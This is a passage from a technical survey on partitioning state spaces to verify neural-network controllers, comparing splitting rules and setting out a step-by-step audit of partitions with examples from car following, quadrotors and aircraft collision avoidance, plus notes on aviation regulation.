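For a double integrator, Rober and colleagues treated the error from a grid of 100 by 100 cells as the lowest achievable. Guided splitting reached that error in two seconds. A uniform grid of 12 by 12 cells took five seconds and still had a larger error.

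The other test was a quadrotor with six state variables that had to avoid an obstacle. The coarsest uniform grid that could prove it safe had five intervals per axis, or 15,625 cells, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting needed at most 750 cells at each step and took 28 seconds, about 49 times as fast. The same researchers' earlier method took 3,796 seconds, but part of the improvement over it came from more efficient optimisation software.

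The two simulation-guided methods solve different problems, so their results don't contradict each other. ReachLP-GSG may have performed poorly because simulation-guided rules tend to tighten the outline of the reachable set, while the comparison measured the area of the set itself.

### Splitting along the expected path

The method most similar to density-driven splitting makes cells small where an engineer expects the system to go. Zhang and Ornik (2026) use it in *Hierarchical Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics via Predicted Reachability* to steer robots whose motion they do not know in advance. Their algorithm draws a straight line from the robot's current state to its goal and repeatedly splits every cell the line crosses until those cells reach a minimum size. Each time the robot enters a new cell, the algorithm draws a new line and splits cells again in the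 same way.

In a simulated workspace of 16 by 16 m with a minimum cell width of 1 m, the adaptive partition had about 82 cells, 68 per cent fewer than the 256 in a uniform grid. Zhang and Ornik do not report how accurate the model was away from the line.

Refining the partition along the line from the current state to the target state is a sensible way to save computation when planning a route, but in a safety proof it has the same weakness as following data density. If the follower is 30 m behind its leader and should be 40 m behind, the line between these states never enters the band below 20 m, so that band stays coarse until the follower is already in it.

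Zhang and Ornik limit the damage by distinguishing three kinds of transition: those they can guarantee, those they can rule out and those that remain uncertain. A coarse cell off the path tends to produce uncertain transitions rather than false guarantees. An engineer who uses any rule that neglects part of the state space would benefit from making the same distinction.

### Making the network follow the grid

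All the rules so far adapt the partition to a finished network. Another option is to choose the grid first and design the network to fit it. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the network the limits of the current cell instead of the exact state. For example, a car at position 0.19 with a speed of 0.01 becomes "position 0 to 0.2, speed 0 to 0.02". Every state in a cell gives the network the same input, so it outputs the same action for all of them. The verifier therefore only has to run the network once per cell and does not need to bound its output.

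Tian and colleagues build the grid into the network as an additional layer, which removes a large source of error in approximating a conventional network. They illustrate this error with Polar, a tool that approximates such a network with a polynomial and an error margin. In their example, the margin for the network grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the margin for the system's motion grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

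The price is a very large number of cells. Jin and colleagues verified four controllers and stopped each search after ten million cells:

| System | Cells visited | Time | Search complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,100 | 2 s | Yes |
| Mountain car | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | Yes |
| Cart with a pole | 10 million | 4.1 hours | No |
| Four cars in a row | 10 million | 6.0 hours | No |

Jin and colleagues list the main safety property of all four as verified, though they say the last two verifications are partial. Those two searches ended before covering every reachable cell. They moved outward from the starting states, so they would have found a collision that occurred soon after the start but could have missed a later one.

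Coarse cells do more harm here than in the other methods because they change how the system behaves. If the near band were one cell, the follower would have to react the same way when it is 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s as when it is 18 m behind and falling back. Jin and colleagues recommend starting with a coarse grid and refining it until the controller earns about the same reward as one trained without a grid. Average reward is a poor test of cell size for rare states, for the same reason that average accuracy is.

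Bak and Tran did something similar for ACAS Xu by rounding the inputs after training, which lets an engineer keep an existing network.

### What the comparisons measure

The comparisons report computing time, the number of cells, or the area or volume of the computed set. None reports accuracy separately for regions with few samples. Most could not have, because they begin with a small box of starting states. For example, the vehicle in the contraction study starts within a 0.2 m by 0.2 m square, with its speed and heading almost fixed.

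Total area can also hide the errors that matter most. Two methods that each wrongly count 50 units of the cars' state space as dangerous get the same score, even if one makes the error at gaps of 60 m, where an engineer will quickly recognise it, and the other makes it just behind the leader, where false alarms are hard to tell from real ones. The highest collision probability among all cells, which Katz and colleagues report, is a better measure for rare states because common states cannot dilute it.

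The annual competitions compare complete tools, so a good result may come from tighter bounds, faster hardware or better splitting. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on neural networks alone, and the ARCH-COMP category that Sasaki and colleagues describe tests them on networks that control moving systems. CORA's result on the robot benchmark shows that splitting still matters, but it does not show which splitting rule is best for rare states.

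The run times from 2021 to 2023 are out of date. With verifiers that run on graphics processors, a uniform grid that once took hours may now be practical for two or three variables. The number of cells each rule needs is a better guide than run time because it does not depend on hardware speed.

### Matching the rule to the problem

The choice should depend on how the engineer obtains the transitions. If a verifier computes them soundly, the adaptive rules can use failed proofs and false alarms to find the cells that need splitting. A good approach is to start with a modest uniform grid, then split the cells that remain unproved or in which the risk varies.

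If the transitions come from samples, the engineer cannot rely on the graph to trigger a split. The engineer instead has to set a maximum cell size based on knowledge of the system, use smaller cells near known dangers, and collect samples in every cell. With only two or three variables, a uniform grid is often the simplest way to do this.

The table includes maximum-entropy partitioning for comparison.

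| Rule | Trigger for a split | Cost | Effect on rare dangerous states | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | None | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Same resolution as everywhere else | Two or three variables, or transitions from samples |
| Maximum entropy | Many samples in the cell | Low; the threshold limits the number of cells | Leaves them in large cells | Fault detection or models of ordinary operation |
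| Mixed decisions | Several possible actions in one cell | One network check for most cells | Splits them only if the action changes nearby | Controllers with a short list of actions, together with a risk rule |
| Varying risk | Next cells with very different collision probabilities | High; millions of cells in the aircraft study | Gives them the smallest cells if the graph shows the danger | Random systems with computed transitions |
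| Failed proof | The verifier cannot decide the cell | Depends on the size of the boundary between safe and unsafe states | Splits them until decided or at the size limit | Mapping which states are safe |
| False alarm | A path in the graph that no real run can follow | One new model check per round | Splits them if they block the proof; fails if arrows are missing | One fixed requirement and computed transitions |
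| Contraction rate | A box that grows beyond a width limit | Low for each box | Treats them like other states unless boxes grow faster there | Following a known set of starting states |
| Distance from simulated runs | Computed states far from the sampled ones | Low in backward analysis; mixed results in forward analysis | Keeps them in the result even if the samples missed them | Working backwards from a known danger |
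| Expected path | A line from the current state to the goal crosses the cell | Low | Leaves them in large cells if they lie off the path | Planning a route, but not proving safety |
| Network trained on a grid | None; the engineer chooses the grid before training | Very many cells, but no need to bound the network | Forces one action on every state in a cell | New controllers with few variables and a fine grid |

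## Auditing a partition and repairing it

The engineer who has to judge a partition often did not build it. They receive a list of cells, the transitions between them and a verdict. The audit below works for any splitting rule and checks whether large cells in sparse regions have affected that verdict. The example is again the density-driven partition for the two cars, in which one of the 41 cells covers every gap below 20 m.

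| Step | Task | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what set the limits of the verified region | The limits are the smallest and largest recorded values |
| 2 | Compare each cell's share of the volume with its share of the samples | A large cell holds few samples |
| 3 | Work backwards from the failure states and mark every cell that can lead to them | The marks include a large, sparse cell, or there are no marks at all |
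| 4 | Check whether the transitions out of these cells come from computation or samples | They come from samples, with few near the failure |
| 5 | Split the marked cells and verify again | A "safe" verdict disappears |
| 6 | Search the undecided cells for real failures | A simulated run fails |
| 7 | Restrict operation or add a fallback controller where there is no proof | The system can leave the permitted region, or the fallback takes over too late |
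| 8 | Report the results for each region | The report gives one percentage for the whole state space |

### What lies outside the verified region

A proof covers only the region that the engineer divided into cells. The limits of that region are easy to defend when they are based on physics or the operating rules, but not when they are copied from the data, because then they can leave out the collision itself.

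Verification tools take the limits of the partitioned region as given. Rober and colleagues assume that the region contains every state the system could have come from, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the system to stay inside it. To test whether it does stay inside, an auditor can look for cells whose reachable set crosses the boundary. If there are any, the graph needs an extra "outside" state, which counts as a failure until someone shows that it is harmless.

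Some limits in the data concern variables that are not part of the state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Their 10,000 images cover positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees, sampled uniformly. But all the images come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. A partition of position and heading would not show this restriction, so it would look complete.

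### Volume against samples

The next check needs only the cell boundaries and the samples. In the car example it gives:

| Gap | Cells | Volume share of each | Sample share of each | Volume share divided by sample share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m | 32 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 |
| 20 to 40 m | 8 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.9 |
| Below 20 m | 1 | 25% | 3% | 8.3 |

A ratio far above 1 shows that data are sparse, but not that the cell is too large, so the auditor also has to check the cell's size. Dividing the near cell into 16 equal parts would leave the ratio for the band at 8.3, because splitting adds no samples. A large cell with a high ratio is typical of density-driven splitting. A small cell with a high ratio is fine if its transitions come from computation, but doubtful if they come from samples. An empty cell has no finite ratio and belongs at the top of the list.

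If the training data and the simulated runs are different, the comparison is worth making with each. The network may be wrong in cells with little training data, and the graph may lack arrows in cells with little simulated data.

### Working backwards from a failure

A sparse cell matters to a safety verdict only if the system can reach a failure from it. Backward reachability finds the states that can lead to failure. It starts with the failure states, finds the states that lead to them in one step, then the states that lead to those, and so on.

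Finding the cells that can lead to a failure takes a few lines of code once the graph is finished. Katz, Corso and colleagues give every failure cell the value 1 and every other cell 0. A cell's value then changes to 1 if any of its arrows leads to a cell with the value 1, and this repeats until no values change. If the arrows include every transition the system can make, a cell that keeps the value 0 is safe. The result for a cell with the value 1 is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to follow the path to the failure.

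In the density-driven partition, the first round assigns the value 1 to the undivided near cell, which covers a quarter of the state space. The next table shows the result for 16 equal cells of 5 m by 5 m/s, with both cars at constant speed. Each entry is the smallest number of seconds within which a collision appears possible.

| Gap | Closing speed −10 to −5 m/s | −5 to 0 m/s | 0 to 5 m/s | 5 to 10 m/s |
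|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 m | Never | Never | 4 | 2 |
| 10 to 15 m | Never | Never | 3 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 m | Never | Never | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 5 m | Never | Never | 1 | 1 |

The 13 cells without a 1 are safe for one second. Every state in the bottom right cell leads to a collision within that time. The other two cells marked 1 are undecided because half the states in each also lead to a collision within that time.

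Over longer periods, the marks exaggerate the danger. Six of the 16 cells, or 38 per cent of the band, appear to lead to a collision within two seconds, but only 25 per cent of the band's states actually do.

### Working backwards through a network

If the verification did not produce a graph, the auditor has to work backwards through the network itself. Running a network in reverse is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. A ReLU, one of the most common building blocks, outputs zero for every negative input. Rober and colleagues avoid the problem with four steps that only use the network forwards:

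1. If the system's motion is nonlinear, replace it with straight-line upper and lower bounds.
2. Ignore the network and use only the physical limits on its actions. Compute a box that contains every state from which some permitted action leads to the failure.
3. Bound the actions that the network can choose inside this box.
4. Shrink the box to the states from which one of those actions may lead to the failure.

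Suppose the follower can change its closing speed v by an amount u between −5 and 3 m/s, spread evenly over one second. The gap then shrinks by v + u/2 metres. Because v is at most 10 m/s, the box in step 2 contains gaps up to 11.5 m. If the network always reduces the closing speed by at least 4 m/s at these gaps, step 4 lowers this limit to 8 m. The smaller box becomes the new target, and the same four steps find the states one second earlier.

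The box has to be an over-approximation, so that every state outside it is certain to avoid the failure. An under-approximation contains only states that are certain to reach the target, so it is useful for proving that a system reaches its goal. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes both at once for networks built from polynomials. If the target is a failure, states in the under-approximation are certain to fail, states outside the over-approximation cannot fail, and the rest are undecided. The algorithm processes the undecided pieces with the largest estimated volume first. This suits an audit because it does not leave a large region until after the data-dense ones.

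Bak and Tran use a different method for the aircraft networks. They round the states to a grid, and the analysis is exact after that. They divide the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they assume a last instruction, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier, and run the network there to check whether it gives that instruction. They keep the states where it does and repeat the process. With the two speeds fixed as in the HorizontalCAS proof, this took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours at most. The forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours, although its networks are smaller.

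Errors build up when each step encloses the previous box in a new one. Akinwande and colleagues limit this by following the starting states forwards for at least three quarters of the time steps and working backwards from the unsafe states for the rest. The system is safe for the whole period if no forward set touches the unsafe states and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets.

### Where the arrows came from

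Backward marking can fail completely on a graph built from samples. The car recordings contain no collision, so no arrow leads to one and the calculation marks only the collision itself. An auditor should treat such a result as a warning. The remedy is to use physical reasoning to mark cells near a known failure, and to treat every cell with too few samples as if it could lead to a failure.

For each of these cells, the auditor needs to know how many independent runs started there and how the engineer chose their starting states. The total number of samples is much less informative. Peper and colleagues drew 19.3 million samples for their simple vehicle, about 90 for each cell, to show with 99 per cent confidence that the unseen transitions have a total probability below 1 per cent. A failure that occupies half a per cent of the state space could still be missing from the samples.

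The auditor can replace the doubtful arrows without rebuilding the whole graph, either by using the equations of motion to compute new reachable sets for the marked cells or by starting new simulator runs throughout each marked cell, including the part closest to the failure. If neither the equations nor a simulator exists, the verdict for these cells should change from "safe" to "unproved".

### Splitting the marked cells

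Dividing the near cell into 16 increases the total from 41 cells to 56. With computed transitions, the verifier can then prove 95 per cent of the state space safe for one second, up from 75 per cent. A further 1.6 per cent is certain to lead to a collision, and 3.1 per cent is undecided. Splitting the two undecided cells again would reduce the undecided share.

Splitting a cell also tests the original proof. Each part of a cell can reach only states that the whole cell could reach, so if the transitions are sound, a safe cell should remain safe after a split. If it does not, the graph was missing a transition or the software has a bug. The sampled graph of the two cars fails this test because the split exposes the empty cell just behind the leader.

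Automatic refinement after false alarms can be slower than using a fine uniform grid. On the mountain car, Peper and colleagues used refinement to increase the number of cells from 400 to about 6,500. The share of safe cells they could verify rose from 8 to 43 per cent, and building the model took 77 minutes. A uniform grid of 10,000 cells took less than a second to build and reached 84 per cent. When a system has only two or three variables, an engineer may do better to lay a fine grid over the whole marked region.

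On the simple vehicle, refinement increased the number of cells from 8,000 to about 15,000, and the verified share fell from 9.4 to 4.5 per cent with the bounding-box method. Peper and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to self-loops. The share may have fallen because it is measured by number of cells, not by volume. Splitting one unproved cell into ten unproved cells lowers the percentage even if every earlier proof still holds. An auditor should compare the verified volume before and after a repair.

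### Searching the undecided cells

Some cells remain undecided even at the smallest size the engineer can practically check. The engineer then searches these cells for a real failure, which is known as falsification. To do this, the engineer turns the requirement into a number, such as the smallest gap during a run, and looks for a starting state that puts the number below the permitted limit.

In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) guide the search with a second neural network. They simulate many pairs of runs that start close together and train the network to predict how far to move the start to move the end by a given amount. To look for a run that reaches a chosen unsafe state, the search simulates a run, moves the start part of the way in the predicted direction and simulates again.

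Suppose the first run in the undecided cell (gaps of 5 to 10 m, closing speeds of 5 to 10 m/s) starts with a gap of 9 m and closes at 6 m/s. One second later, the gap is 3 m. The search has a target gap of −1 m, and each new run covers half the remaining distance to it. The second run starts at 7 m and ends with a gap of 1 m. The third starts at 6 m and ends at 0 m, which is a collision.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 20 systems with up to six state variables. They report that it found failures in significantly fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, a widely used tool. If the search finds no failure in a cell, however, the cell remains undecided because the search may have missed one.

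Searching also saves effort before a proof. Akinwande and colleagues (2026) test sampled states in a box whose states are all supposed to reach the goal. They can shrink the box until every sample reaches it, and only then run the demanding computation that certifies the box.

Bak and Tran search the rounded system for collisions. If a collision does not happen with the original networks, they refine the partition by halving one of the grid widths and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system, though it could take impractically long.

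### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Falsification finds a failure but does not show how common failures are. Importance sampling estimates their frequency by drawing more samples where failures are likely and giving each of those samples less weight. If state x occurs in real use with probability p(x) and the engineer samples it with probability q(x), a failure at x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

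Suppose the marked cells account for 0.1 per cent of real driving, and one in ten states in them leads to a collision. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000. The table compares two ways of using 10,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Runs in marked cells | Expected collisions | Weight of each | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling as in real use | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
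| Half of the runs in marked cells | 5,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 4% |

Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs to be as accurate. To decide where to place the extra runs, an engineer can use the backward marks or a failure predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker versions of an agent.

The method assumes that p is known, but for rare states it often isn't. If the figure of 0.1 per cent comes from 10 recordings out of 10,000, it has a typical relative error of about 32 per cent, and so does the final estimate, however many simulations the engineer runs. A region that q leaves out entirely contributes no failures to the estimate, so it is safer to keep some runs in every cell.

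### Restricting operation or handing over control

The simplest repair is to keep the system out of the unproved region. Bak and Tran did this by limiting the equipped aircraft to speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Their proof for the rounded system took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, but it covers less than a fifth of the system's intended speed range. The lower limit also leaves little margin, because they found a real collision in the original system at 964 ft/s.

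A restriction works only if something enforces it. A car's state depends partly on other drivers, so a rule against gaps below 20 m cannot prevent another car from pulling in closer than that. In such cases, the engineer can add a fallback controller that is simpler than the network and easier to prove safe. A monitor tracks the state and switches control to the fallback before the network can cause a failure.

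The handover has to happen early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² and the leader keeps a constant speed. A follower closing at v m/s then needs v²/10 metres to stop closing. If the monitor checks once a second and the network does not accelerate in between, the follower can use up another v metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore hand over when the gap is less than

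v + v²/10.

This is 14.4 m at a closing speed of 8 m/s and 20 m at 10 m/s. The three cells with a possible collision within one second all lie below 10 m, so handing over to the fallback only in those cells would be too late for some cars. The engineer needs a separate backward calculation, with the fallback in place of the network, to find the states from which even the fallback cannot prevent a collision.

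Coarse cells also trigger the fallback unnecessarily. If the monitor treats the whole near band as one unproved cell, it brakes even for a follower that is 18 m behind and already dropping back. If it uses the formula above, it takes over in only about a fifth of the band.

### Reporting results by region

A single percentage can hide the near band completely. Weighted by the recorded samples, the proved share is 97 per cent even before the repair. After the repair, a report by region looks like this:

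| Gap | Share of samples | Proved safe for one second | Certain to collide | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 40 m | 27% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 20 m | 3% | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Whole state space | 100% | 95% | 2% | 3% |

The last row is correct but doesn't show that all the remaining danger is in one band. A useful report also gives the period the proof covers, the source of the transitions, the size of the largest cell in each band, and any model error the proof includes.

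Averages over encounters have a similar weakness. Bak and Tran note that developers of aircraft systems often run a large set of simulations and compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for data that represent the conditions of use, and such data may include few rare states. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 10 of the Act requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently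 representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose.

EASA also expects developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a machine-learning component must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain must guide how developers select, collect and prepare data. The domain's limits should therefore come from the intended operation rather than from the recorded data. The same article finds that regulators' guidelines do not yet name tools or methods for meeting such objectives.

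In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain, along with controls on the quality and representativeness of the data. The 10,000 car samples could pass a test of representativeness, since the 3 per cent recorded at less than 20 m may match how often drivers follow that closely. Completeness, however, requires enough data in every relevant part of the domain. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* covers both, as well as corner cases, which are unusual combinations of conditions. When the state has only a few variables, one way to check completeness is to compare each cell's volume with its number of samples.

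A more detailed aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released in June 2026, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document on reinforcement learning, a common way of training controllers.

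ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, comes closer to addressing rare states. It calls for developers to deal with known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones.

### Costs and limits of the audit

The whole repair adds 15 cells for the two cars, but the same split in six dimensions would add 4,095. The largest system Akinwande and colleagues test has six state variables, and two earlier tools ran out of time on it until the researchers chose a coarser setting. Albool and Shoukry handle much larger networks, but these are stand-ins for the original systems. Their proofs apply to the stand-ins, and they check the connection to the originals only by experiment.

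Image inputs have too many dimensions to divide directly. Katz, Corso and colleagues connected a generator network to the network they wanted to verify, as Toledo and colleagues did. This reduced the input from 128 pixels to four numbers, two of which are the aircraft's position and heading, and they could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The proof again covers only generated images, so they check the generator by looking for the closest generated image to each training image. This would reveal a poor generator, but it can't detect conditions missing from the training images. If none of them shows a wet runway, the generator can score well without producing one.

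Without equations or a simulator, the auditor cannot compute new transitions or search an undecided cell. The auditor can only collect new data in that cell, for example on a test track with a soft dummy car, or keep the system out of it.

The audit also depends on a complete list of failures, because backward reachability starts from that list. In the car example, the only listed failure is the follower hitting the leader. A follower that brakes hard at 70 m for no reason gets a perfect result, although the car behind may run into it. The state contains only the gap to the leader and the closing speed, so no division of this state space, however fine, can reveal that collision. To detect it, the audit needs another variable and another failure condition, which someone has to think of before the audit begins.
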